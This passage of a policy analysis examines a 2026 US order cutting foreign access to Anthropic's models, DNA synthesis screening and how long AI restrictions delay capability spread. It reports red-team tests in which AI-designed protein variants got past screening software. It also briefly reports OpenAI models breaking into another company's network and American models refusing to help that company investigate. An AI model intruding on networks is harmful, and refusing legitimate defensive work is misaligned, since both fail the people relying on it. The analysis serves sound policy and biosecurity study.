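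Neither provision fits the order well. The law firm Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services. But it is hard to justify cutting off a hospital in Britain under a rule about Chinese and Russian military intelligence.

The emerging-technology provision requires interagency review and public notice. Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives asked Lutnick whether he had followed these requirements, or on what basis he claimed to bypass them. In their letter, published by Representative Liccardo's office as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they also asked whether the department had tested rival models against the same standard.

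### Whether using a model is an export

If an American company releases controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States, export law treats the release as an export to that person's home country, or a "deemed export". The dispute is over whether a company releases technology when its AI model answers a user's question.

Rozenshtein distinguishes three things the government might be trying to control. They differ considerably in whom the controls would affect and how well the law supports them.

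| Object of the control | People affected | Main legal difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Foreign employees who handle the file | Little, because the weights are the technology itself |
| Dangerous answers | Users who ask for certain technical information | The letter named no such answers |
| Any use of the model | Every foreign user | BIS has not traditionally treated remote use of software as an export |

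A control on model weights would have little effect on ordinary users, because the weights never leave Anthropic's servers. It could also prevent some of the company's researchers from fixing the weakness that worried the government.

The argument for controlling a model's answers is that they could contain technology, which the regulations define to include information necessary for developing or using a controlled item, such as software for cyber attacks. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* objects that Lutnick's letter restricted the models themselves and did not identify any controlled item that their answers would help to make.

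The government's past positions count against its authority to require licences for using the model. In advisory opinions published in 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not treat remote access to software as an export, provided the customer received no technology or source code. In 2016 it added that merely having potential access to technology is not a release. The House's January bill on remote access would have been unnecessary if BIS already had power over such access, and BIS's November rule on rented chips did not rely on that power.

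The government's best reply is that distillation lets a foreign developer acquire some of the technology just by using the model. Harvard Law Review answers that engineers can laboriously work back from an ordinary finished program to its source code, yet the regulations exclude finished programs from the deemed-export rule. This comparison is persuasive but not decisive, because Anthropic has itself complained of large-scale distillation. Even so, distillation takes a great many questions, so it would justify limits on bulk use better than a ban on even one question from a foreigner.

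An American customer, Legion LegalTech, sued the government on 23 June because its developers in Canada had lost access to Fable 5. The company argued that no existing export classification covers access to a model in the cloud, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*. The government lifted the controls a week later, so the court may never rule on that argument.

### Whether speech rights apply

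The digital-rights group EFF objects on constitutional grounds. In the 1990s it fought export controls on encryption in court and helped establish that computer code is a form of speech protected by the First Amendment. EFF argues that restricting access to AI models raises the same concerns, because people need these tools to express themselves and share knowledge.

The comparison with the encryption cases fits open-weight models better than Fable 5, because those cases were about people who wanted to publish their code, and Anthropic keeps its code and weights secret. But a Fable user still receives text, and a ban on receiving text from an American company looks more like a restriction on speech than a ban on receiving a machine does.

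Some export and sanctions rules already reflect this concern. The export regulations exempt software that has been widely published, which gives Anthropic a plausible defence, according to Harvard Law Review. Its weakness is that millions of people could use Fable 5 but none had a copy. Legion LegalTech's lawsuit cited the protection for "informational materials" in American sanctions law, but Lutnick relied on a different statute that has no such protection. Even if a court found that the order restricted speech, the government could try to justify it on security grounds, but it would have to explain why it needed such a broad ban.

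### Depending on another country's models

Foreign governments had worried for years that Washington might cut off their access to American technology. In *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, Nolan (2026) quotes the Oxford professor Sandra Wachter, who described the shutdown as "something that we have always known, but never really felt". Al Carns, a British member of parliament, complained that British hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost access to Fable 5. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it.

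Canada's government had gained access to Mythos only that month (Rieger, 2026, *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models*). Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, called the order a "massive wake-up call". Cohere sells an alternative to American models, so Gomez had a commercial interest in the warning, but officials without such an interest reacted similarly. A European Commission spokesman said that emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners".

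The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* reports that European researchers disagreed about what to do. Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich wants European countries to invest jointly in models and chips, as they once did in Airbus. Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen thinks Europe needs several AI companies of its own, because nobody can rely on commercial developers to keep releasing open weights. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute doubts that Europe could ever compete with Mythos. He would instead secure access through contracts tied to data centres in Europe, backed by credible threats over trade.

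Röttger's proposal is quicker than building European models, but a contract with Anthropic would not have helped in June, because the company had to obey the US government whatever it had promised its customers. Only the threat of retaliation against the United States would have had any influence. Building European models would remove the dependence but take many years. The European Commission proposed in early June to triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years, and the continent is also short of electricity and leading AI companies. Open-weight models are already available, and many of the best are Chinese.

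In August, five American senators warned that companies and governments would plan around the risk of another shutdown by adopting Chinese models. Their letter, published by Senator Gillibrand's office (2026), reported that the share price of one Chinese AI developer had roughly doubled after the June order. This is weak evidence that customers switched, because a share price reflects what investors expect. The senators' other example is more direct. When OpenAI's models broke into another company's network in July, that company used a Chinese model to investigate because the American ones kept refusing to help.

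### Gold Eagle and the trusted partners

OpenAI also limited a release that June, without being ordered to. On 26 June, at the administration's request, it gave GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had approved, according to *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026). OpenAI called this a short-term step and released the model more widely in July. It had good reason to agree to the brief delay, because it had just watched the government shut down its main competitor's best models.

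The administration then set up the permanent arrangements that Trump's order had called for. On 14 July it announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse in which government agencies and companies use frontier models to find software flaws, confirm them and coordinate repairs. K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) lists the Treasury, the Department of Homeland Security and the Department of War as the bodies running it, "in voluntary collaboration" with industry. This coordination could help with the backlog of repairs that overwhelmed open-source maintainers after Anthropic's search for flaws.

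Officials finished the framework for reviewing new models by the 1 August deadline and presented it to AI companies at the White House three days later. The companies at the meeting agreed to it, according to Fortune (2026), but the administration does not plan to publish it. The public therefore does not know which models it covers, how capable a model must be to qualify, or who the trusted partners are. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that it was also unclear whether any foreign government could be a partner.

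Keeping the hacking test secret is reasonable, because attackers could learn from a published test which abilities matter, and developers could train their models to score below the threshold. Keeping the rules on who gets access secret is harder to defend. Semafor pointed out that a small developer that was not at the meeting has to decide whether to join without knowing the terms. A security company left off the list has no published criteria to meet and no obvious way to appeal.

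The White House says participation in Gold Eagle is voluntary. TNW's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* argues that if Anthropic and OpenAI cannot release their best models until the government approves the list of partners, the government controls distribution without any law giving it that power. Kahn had concluded in June that the United States already had a mandatory licensing system but would not acknowledge it. He quotes Dean Ball, who briefly worked on AI policy for the administration, as writing that "the requirements change constantly and are always a secret".

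No public text requires a developer to take part, so the White House is right that participation is formally voluntary. In practice, a developer that declines a request knows that Lutnick can send another letter. According to Sacks, this happened in June, when Anthropic turned down a request and an order followed. The senators evidently shared this worry, because they asked which laws officials rely on when they request changes to a model while export controls remain possible.

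### What the leaked bill would require

Anthropic says it wants governments to be able to block dangerous models, under a law with clear standards and a fair process. In an essay published days before the letter, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed letting officials stop a model's release if outside assessors found "unacceptable risks".

On 16 October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to TNW's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Outside evaluators would not need a licence. The bill would also override some state laws, though Anthropic promised to rewrite that part. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress.

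The June order would probably have failed this test. Lutnick gave no reasons in his letter, and a judge would have wanted evidence that Fable 5 could soon cause a catastrophe that other available models could not. Anthropic has an obvious interest in such a rule after its experience that month, but so does any company or customer that could lose a model overnight.

Requiring a government to prove that a catastrophe is imminent before it acts is more sensible for hosted models than for open-weight ones. If a hosted model proves more dangerous than expected, its developer can withdraw it within hours, so a court can wait for good evidence with little risk. An open-weight release cannot be reversed, so a government would have to act beforehand, when it would be hardest to prove that any harm was imminent. One remedy would be to let officials impose a short emergency pause that they must then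 justify in court, with a lower standard of proof for irreversible releases.

### How precise the order was

In *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, Hoefer (2026) distinguishes two ways of deciding when to restrict a model. A government can restrict models based on how much they add to what an adversary can already do, or it can restrict any model with a sensitive capability, regardless of what else is available. The first approach leads to fewer restrictions, but officials need current knowledge of every rival model. The second is much easier to administer, and it lets officials act without waiting for proof, before a capability has spread too far to be recalled. But nearly every frontier model has some capability that officials could call sensitive.

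The order achieved little, judged by what Fable 5 could do that other models could not. Anthropic tested several less capable models, including a Chinese one, and found that they could identify the flaws described in Amazon's report. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but more than 100 experts on cybersecurity and technology policy also urged the government to reverse the decision, arguing that the models helped defenders more than attackers. Anthropic also says that researchers at the Commerce Department's testing centre consider both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

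The government may have had another reason. Semafor reported that officials worried Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. Anthropic says officials never raised the issue, according to Hoefer. If that was the concern, removing the partner would have dealt with it without taking Fable 5 away from the public.

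Nationality was also a poor way to pick out dangerous users. Suppose a model has 100 million users, of whom 80 million are foreign, and 1,000 of the foreigners work for hostile intelligence services. These figures are invented, but the proportions matter more than the totals:

| Who loses access | People blocked | People blocked for each hostile agent |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100 million | 100,000 |
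| All foreigners | 80 million | 80,000 |
| Nationals of a few hostile countries, with 1 million users | 1 million | 1,000 |

The order would therefore have been almost as indiscriminate even if Anthropic had been able to sort its users by nationality. A narrower restriction, covering only nationals of hostile countries, could be evaded, because an intelligence service can give its agents foreign passports or have them work through a front company. The list of approved organisations made access to Mythos 5 easier to control but excluded nearly everyone who had a legitimate use for it.

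### How much power the government had

Anthropic withdrew its best products within hours of receiving a letter, even though investors valued it at $965 billion and Bremmer and Suleyman had described big technology companies as sovereign in the digital world three years earlier. Anthropic thought the order was unjustified, and lawyers doubted that it was legal. A court might eventually have ruled for the company, but Anthropic could not risk criminal penalties while it waited. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, notes that Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it another reason to avoid a long fight.

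The government had this power because Anthropic is an American company and ran the models on computers that Anthropic controlled. The same letter would not have stopped people from using an open-weight model they had already downloaded, or a model hosted by a Chinese company. Each sudden shutdown also gives customers a reason to switch to models that the American government cannot restrict, so the power may shrink if the government uses it often.

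The order protected one state's control over a powerful technology and showed its allies how little control they had. Britain and France could still tax and police their citizens as before, but they had no say over whether their hospitals and security agencies could use Fable 5.

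## Restricting the materials of synthetic biology

The June order shut out every foreign user of Fable 5 because officials could not tell which ones were dangerous. A company that makes custom DNA can be more selective because it receives each customer's name and the sequence they want.

Machines build synthetic DNA from sequences stored on a computer. Most laboratories buy it from specialist suppliers, typically for $70 to $210 a gene. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), published by IFP, a Washington think tank, calls these suppliers the best choke point in biology. Its writers are not neutral, because they work for Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that funds DNA screening, but they compared DNA with more than 200 alternatives, from pipettes to safety cabinets.

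They give three reasons. First, almost every way of engineering a pandemic pathogen uses synthetic DNA. Second, an order for a smallpox gene reveals far more about a customer's purpose than an order for pipettes. Third, only about 200 companies sell gene-length DNA, because making it accurately is difficult. But synthetic DNA is getting cheaper. The DNA for one virus cost $300,000 in 2002 and would now cost less than $1,000.

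### How suppliers screen an order

Practice varies, but screening usually has four steps:

1. Software compares the sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins and flags close matches. According to *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology*, it checks both the DNA and the protein that the DNA encodes.
2. A specialist looks at each match, since dangerous organisms share many genes with harmless ones.
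3. The supplier checks who the customer is, where they work and whether their stated purpose is plausible.
4. The supplier ships the order, asks for more information or refuses. It may also report the customer to the authorities.

Suppliers can't simply refuse every flagged order, because people who develop vaccines and tests need DNA from dangerous pathogens.

Nearly all flagged orders are harmless, even with good software. If a supplier gets 100,000 orders a year, one of them malicious, and its software flags 1% of harmless orders, staff have to clear about 1,000 false alarms for one real threat. Cruder software produces more false alarms. *Red-teaming as an imperative for strengthening synthetic nucleic acid screening* cites a test of BLAST, a standard program for comparing sequences, in which an average of 34% of results wrongly indicated a similarity to something dangerous.

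Clearing false alarms need not cost much. IFP cites a study in which a customer check cost $14.04 with a human reviewer and $1.18 with AI assistance, at similar or better accuracy. Delay may cost more. *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers* points out that suppliers that screen risk losing customers who want fast delivery and few questions. Because these suppliers bear the full cost of screening that benefits everyone, many large suppliers want governments to require their competitors to screen too.

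### The law in December 2026

| | Binding | Voluntary or proposed |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Recipients of federal life-science funding must buy from certified suppliers, with full effect from October 2027 | Screening of other customers' orders; two bills in Congress |
| European Union | No EU-wide duty to screen | A draft law covering every supplier |
| United Kingdom | No duty to screen | Government guidance since October 2024 |

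The American policy dates from 5 November 2026. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes the policy's terms. To be certified, a supplier must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code), verify its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The standards agency NIST will test the screening software and try to get past it. Under the 2024 rules that this policy replaced, suppliers vouched for their own compliance.

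An institution that breaks the rules can lose its federal funding for up to five years, even if only one of its researchers was at fault. But the policy doesn't cover privately funded buyers, and *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that about a quarter of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. A future administration could also revise the policy, and NIST's work depends on money that Congress may not provide.

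Legislation could close the gap. The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* would direct the Commerce Department to write binding rules for suppliers, and the House has its own bill. If they aren't enacted before this Congress ends in early January, their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

The European Commission proposed its Biotech Act in December 2025. The act would require every business that sells or makes synthetic DNA in the EU to screen orders, with fines of up to 5% of worldwide annual revenue, according to *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026). Mehta and Hopkins expect its adoption in 2027. Health ministers held their first policy debate on it only in June (Agence Europe, *EU Council adopts position on European biotech directive*). The EU's economic and social advisory committee wants to go further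 and require customers to have a licence to receive sensitive products, as governments do with chemicals used to make illegal drugs (EESC, 2026).

Britain's screening guidance covers both sequences and customers, but nobody can enforce it. The government has named compulsory screening as a priority. According to IFP, British analysts estimated that it would return £3.50 for every £1 spent, a net gain of £150 million a year, which implies an annual cost of about £60 million. The cost is more certain than the benefit, which depends on how likely an attack with synthetic DNA is, and no such attack has ever happened.

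### Tests of the software

AI design tools threaten screening because people can use them to design proteins that work like a known toxin but don't resemble it closely enough for screening software to catch. Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues at Microsoft and elsewhere published the main test of this in Science in October 2025. They used AI to design more than 70,000 variants of 72 dangerous proteins and ran them through four screening programs, without making any of the proteins.

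*Red-teaming as an imperative* reports that variants got past at least one of the programs in every case. After the developers patched their software, it caught an average of 97% of the variants most likely to work. Developers could thus fix most of the weakness quickly once somebody had found it.

A variant that gets through the software would not necessarily do harm. A later laboratory experiment on harmless proteins suggested that current tools cannot easily produce functional proteins that are different enough to escape the patched software.

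*The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, July 2026) tested whether the patched programs could recognise short pieces of such variants. The team, which included some of the same researchers, cut 5,505 sequences into about 700,000 pieces and added 1,036 harmless sequences for comparison. Two of the four programs still worked well on pieces of 50 nucleotides, and the others improved after upgrades. At that length, the four scored between about 0.5 and 0.8 on a scale where 1 means every answer is right and 0 is no better than guessing.

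The result is reassuring about short pieces, but it can't show how many variants escape overall, because the researchers included only those that at least three of the programs had already caught as whole sequences. Several of the researchers also work for companies that sell DNA or screening software. But they say that today's programs will become useless if AI learns to design working proteins with little resemblance to natural ones. *Beyond sequence similarity* proposes software that predicts what a sequence does, starting with toxins. Wittmann and colleagues found no such software ready for use.

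### Suppliers that do not screen

Even good screening software offers no protection if a supplier doesn't use it. In 2025, IFP had a short fragment of the Ebola genome delivered to a shared office, and the supplier asked no questions. IFP also cites a 2025 study suggesting that many suppliers shipped potentially dangerous sequences without adequate checks. Critics disputed the study's method, but IFP says several unpublished studies support its general conclusion.

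A simple model shows how much coverage matters. Suppose a malicious customer picks a supplier at random. A share c of suppliers screen, and screening catches the order with probability e. After a refusal, there is a probability r that the police stop the customer or that the customer gives up. Otherwise the customer tries again. The chance of eventually getting the DNA is:

(1 − ce) / (1 − ce(1 − r))

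If screening catches 90% of dangerous orders, the chances are:

| Suppliers that screen | r = 10% | r = 50% | r = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 98% | 90% | 84% |
| 50% | 92% | 71% | 58% |
| 80% | 80% | 44% | 30% |
| 100% | 53% | 18% | 11% |

Even if every supplier screens its orders, refusing a buyer achieves little when the refusal has no consequences. This is a good argument for the American policy's reporting rules and for keeping records that investigators can trace.

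IFP's own model also includes people who don't order at all because they fear arrest. In the model, patchy screening has almost no benefit, but the benefit grows rapidly once coverage passes 50% to 60%, and screening becomes a substantial barrier at about 80%. This deterrent depends on customers not knowing which suppliers screen. IFP compares it with LoJack, a hidden transmitter for tracing stolen cars. Car theft fell sharply in cities that adopted LoJack, although fewer than 2% of cars had one. Unlike car thieves, though, Bostrom's apocalyptic residual may not care about going to prison. Certification also makes secrecy somewhat harder to maintain, because honest buyers have to know which suppliers qualify.

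Reaching 80% will be hard without China. The United States has about 25% of suppliers of gene-length DNA and the EU has 11%, so full coverage in both would reach only 36%. China has another 33% and no national screening rules, although large Chinese suppliers such as BGI have joined an international consortium whose members promise to screen. *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) gives a wider count of more than 700 suppliers, but outsiders can identify screening at only a small fraction of them.

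American rules have some effect abroad. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that American customers buy 30% to 40% of the world's synthetic DNA, and foreign suppliers want their business. IFP knows of a German company that adopted better screening software because its customers wanted to qualify for American grants. A supplier with no such customers has less reason to change.

### Desktop machines and natural pathogens

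A laboratory with its own synthesiser doesn't need to order DNA. Few laboratories have one of these benchtop machines so far, but the machines are becoming able to make longer sequences. The new American policy requires them to run only jobs that approved screening software has authorised, which NTI considers a strength of the policy.

The requirement covers only new machines. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University warns that machines already in laboratories could still be misused, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of Science's reporting. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy back old machines but doesn't require it. IFP argues that building controls in now would be far easier than refitting thousands of machines later. Yet in November, Monrad, Janika and Tessa wrote in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (2026) that, as far as they could tell,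 nobody in the world was working on this full-time.

They also warn that, with new laboratory methods, screening only gene-length DNA is no longer enough. Shorter pieces are harder to judge, and up to five times as many companies make them. No supplier can see what a customer buys elsewhere, so companies and researchers have begun work on a clearinghouse where suppliers could compare suspicious orders.

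Some dangerous work requires no synthetic DNA. Aum Shinrikyo and the Soviet weapons programme both used natural organisms, so DNA screening would not have stopped either. IFP considers collections of live pathogens a choke point of comparable importance. Sentinel Bio is starting a programme on these collections and on companies and automated laboratories that do experiments for clients. Gronvall also wants governments to spend more on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help however an outbreak began.

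### Biological AI models and their data

Some researchers want similar limits on AI models trained on DNA or protein sequences. Scientists use these models to help design medicines and enzymes, and have used one, Evo 2, to design working viruses that infect bacteria. In *Deterrence by Resilience* (2026), Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues treat controls on biological data and on biological AI tools as separate parts of prevention, alongside DNA screening.

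Evo 2's developers tried the data approach by leaving out the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants, and reported in 2025 that the model performed poorly on such viruses. But they also published the weights, and other researchers found later that year that further training on viral data restored some of the missing ability. Leaving out data therefore makes an open model less dangerous as released, but a skilled user can undo part of the protection. EleutherAI's filtered language model was more resistant to further training.

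The protection would last longer if the data were also hard to get. Researchers writing in Science in February 2026 proposed sorting biological data by risk, keeping most of it open and requiring checks only for access to the most hazardous part. Known viral genomes are already online, so the proposal can help most with new data, especially experimental results showing which changes make a pathogen more dangerous. Wittmann and colleagues already restrict the data behind their July study, which other scientists must apply for through IBBIS, a biosecurity organisation in Geneva.

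The burden of these restrictions falls mainly on people who study dangerous viruses for good reasons. Evo 2 helps a virologist less than a plant breeder, and its gaps hinder vaccine designers as well as attackers. Applications for data also take time, and they favour scientists at well-known institutions. Nobody can yet weigh this burden against the attacks prevented, because the experiments measure models' capabilities rather than how people use them.

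Watermarking would not restrict researchers' access. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes SynthID Bio, a Google DeepMind prototype that marks AI-generated proteins without impairing their function. A supplier could then recognise AI-designed proteins in an order. This would help only with models whose developers add the watermark.

### How DNA compares with chips

Screening DNA is much cheaper than controlling chips. A DNA supplier can check a new customer for $14 or less and still make the sale, while the November rule on rented chips disrupted a great deal of cloud business. Screening can also leave nearly everyone's access intact, because suppliers get real evidence from a DNA sequence about how the buyer will use it, whereas officials get none from inspecting a chip.

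It also reaches the small groups that chip controls miss, because it applies even to a single $100 order. Chip controls work better against governments, because a state can make DNA in its own laboratories and the Biological Weapons Convention provides no inspectors to look for it.

The greatest weakness of DNA screening is that it depends on so many suppliers. Chip controls need the help of only a few allies, but hundreds of companies can make DNA, and a customer refused by one can try another. Wide adoption would require China's cooperation, which the chip controls were not designed to secure.

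China has better reasons to cooperate here, since an engineered pandemic would endanger its people as much as anyone else's. But Mehta and Hopkins warn that mistrust between the two countries discourages them from sharing information about suspicious customers. Without that information, a person refused in one country can order from the other.

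## How long a restriction lasts and what the time is for

Restrictions on AI rarely keep a capability from small groups permanently. Training methods improve, so later developers can reproduce an old capability for less money, and eventually one of them publishes the weights. A restriction is therefore about as valuable as the time it gains, provided that people use that time.

### How fast a capability becomes affordable

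Suppose it costs C to train the first model with some capability, and a group has a budget of B. If the cost falls by a factor of r each year, it will be C / r^t after t years. The group can afford the model once C / r^t equals B, and solving for t gives:

t = ln(C/B) / ln(r)

If training a model with a given capability first costs $100 million, the cost has to fall by a factor of 1,000 before a group with $100,000 can train one. That takes about 6.3 years if the cost falls threefold each year, and 3 years if it falls tenfold. At the tenfold rate, a group with $1 million can train one only a year before a group with $100,000.

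*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that training a program to recognise images with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The cost fell nearly fourfold a year.

Estimates for language models vary widely. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a study of 231 models from 2012 to 2023, in which the computing power needed for a given result halved every 8.4 months. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess that it falls tenfold each year, with 80% confidence that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. The highest estimate is in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, by MIRI, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. That paper tracks the models that reached each level of ability with the least training.

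| Estimate | Yearly fall in computing power needed | Time from $100 million to $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Models from 2012 to 2023 | 2.7-fold | 7 years |
| Epoch AI | 10-fold (2 to 50) | 3 years (10 to 1.8) |
| MIRI | 60-fold | 1.7 years |

Falling chip prices shorten these times further. If each dollar also buys 1.3 times as much computing power every year, the 7 years become 5.5.

The estimates are uncertain because developers seldom disclose how much computing power they used. Epoch AI points out that a tenfold yearly gain would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier and has a broadly similar design. Better training data and distillation probably explain part of the gain. Some improvements also help large training runs more than small ones. In one experiment, the transformer design behind today's language models was 6.3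 times as efficient as an older design in a small run and 26 times as efficient in a run thirty times larger. A group with little money may therefore gain less from new methods than the averages suggest.

The group also has to pay to run the model. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of reaching a given test score fell five- to tenfold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. For the highest scores on a test of graduate-level science, it fell 31-fold. Over the same period, the newest models became 3 to 18 times more expensive to run each year, because they were larger and reasoned for longer. So even without any restriction, a new capability may be too expensive for a small group at first, but the price soon drops.

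### The fastest route

A group can also get the capability without training its own model, if somebody steals the weights, copies the model by distillation or releases an equally capable one. The delay is therefore the shortest of four times:

delay = min(retraining, theft, distillation, open release)

If retraining a restricted model would take three years but another developer publishes a similar model after six months, the restriction lasts six months. Chip controls that slow only the retraining do little to lengthen the delay.

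Nobody knows these times in advance, and having several routes shortens the wait even when each is slow. Suppose that the average wait would be six years for retraining alone, four for theft, two for distillation and one for open release, and that each route is as likely to open in one month as in any other. The average wait until one of them opens is:

1 / (1/6 + 1/4 + 1/2 + 1/1) = 0.52 years

The wait is about six months. Perfect security against theft would add only one month, while preventing open release would roughly double the wait. The numbers are invented, but whenever one route is much faster than the others, blocking it would add much more time than blocking any other.

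In 2026 hacking ability spread fastest through open release. Anthropic limited Claude Mythos 5 to approved organisations in June. On 4 November the Chinese developer Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the two models did about equally well on three new simulated networks, though neither completed the hardest one. Vetting the users of Mythos 5 therefore gained about five months, and Sebastian Mallaby's prediction of an equally capable Chinese open model came true. Moonshot is one of the companies that Anthropic accused of distilling Claude, but the accusation doesn't establish how Kimi K3.1 Pro acquired its skill.

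### How far behind open-weight models are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag by taking each open-weight model's score on a general index and finding the first day a publicly available closed model had matched it. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights were released and 93 days behind on 3 December. The lag grows by a day each day until somebody releases a better open model.

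Tests of hacking ability give longer lags. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at 4 to 7 months, based on the Chinese model GLM-5.2. By October, its successor, GLM-5.3, was the best open-weight model for hacking, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

| Ability | Source and date | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| General | Epoch AI, average since January, published in May 2026 | 4 months |
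| Hacking | AISI, July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Hacking | Epoch AI, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| General | Raschka, December 2026 | 3 months |
| Hacking | AISI, December 2026 | About 5 months, from the two models' release dates |

An open model can lag behind closed ones by different amounts on different tasks. NIST found that GLM-5.2, released in June, matched a closed model from February at hacking, but overall it matched only one from the previous December. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so results on public benchmarks may make open models look better than they are.

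These lags also start from the closed model's public release. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Any extra time helps defenders only if the company tells them what is coming.

The leading open-weight model is Chinese, so an American ban on publishing weights would have left the three-month lag unchanged. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind on 3 December, so without the Chinese models the lag would have been about six months.

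Once the weights are public, using them is cheap. At list prices, a long attempt on one of AISI's simulated networks cost about $85 with either of two closed Claude models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, though V4-Pro did not get as far. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a home computer's graphics card matched frontier models within a year. By then a group does not need to rent a server, so no cloud provider can notice what it is doing.

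### Why the leaders stay ahead

Better methods help the leading developers as well as those catching up. Pilz and colleagues call the falling cost of an old capability the "access effect" and the growing capability that a fixed budget buys the "performance effect". Suppose methods and chips together improve tenfold in a year. A capability that cost $100 million then costs $10 million, so more developers can afford it. But a company that still has $100 million can train a model that would have cost $1 billion the year before.

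If everyone's budget stays the same, the leader remains the same number of years ahead. But leaders' budgets have been growing. Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate that spending on the largest training runs doubled every two years. If spending grows at that rate and costs fall tenfold a year, each year's new capabilities would take about two months longer than the previous year's to reach a group with a fixed budget.

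The companies that spend most will therefore usually discover dangerous capabilities first. Pilz and colleagues want governments to require these companies to test for such capabilities and share what they find, so that others can prepare before malicious users catch up. The companies can also use their stronger models for defence, as Anthropic did with Project Glasswing.

A lead is less useful when a capability has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits were over 99% accurate by the early 2000s, so later ones had little room to improve and smaller developers caught up. If a model is already good enough to help someone make a dangerous pathogen, it may not matter that a better model exists. Pilz and colleagues warn that even a very capable model of proteins may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker model.

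### The case for building defences

The AI policy researcher Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, thinks that governments should use the delay to prepare rather than try to make it permanent. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), she accepts that AI may help terrorists carry out catastrophic attacks. But terrorists need only a model that reaches some fixed level, such as the ability to help a novice hack a power grid, and reaching that level gets cheaper every year. Governments can track frontier models much more easily than those that only reach that level, because training a frontier model takes an enormous data centre.

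Toner asks readers to imagine that a nuclear bomb required less and less uranium each year. Inspectors could begin by watching enrichment plants, but they would end up watching anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. Controls on AI misuse would likewise become more intrusive and less effective.

She calls the adaptation window the "adaptation buffer" and suggests two ways to lengthen it. Developers can delay open releases, and researchers can forecast dangerous capabilities earlier. Her buffer starts as soon as there is a clear forecast, so it can be longer than the time open-weight models take to catch up. In 2025 she thought it had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens, because OpenAI had warned that its models were close to doing so. If she was right, governments have had well over a year to prepare for this danger.

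Toner does not promise that this will be enough. She is pessimistic about our chances if several new dangers arrive within a few years, or if a new technique suddenly makes models that are already public much better at hacking.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are more sceptical of restriction. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) argued for resilience, a society's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it, over non-proliferation. They restated the case a year later in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that non-proliferation depends on a single choke point, so one discovery that made training much cheaper could defeat it. The damage would be worse if governments had neglected other defences. They estimate that restricting AI models gains a few months at most.

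Kapoor and Narayanan's best evidence comes from computer security. Programs have been better than people at finding software flaws for years, and anyone could download them. Defenders had better access to the systems they were testing, so the programs became standard defensive tools. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that earlier changes of this kind were painful and teenagers once brought down major shopping sites and search engines. They also accept that restricting access to advanced AI might help in the short run.

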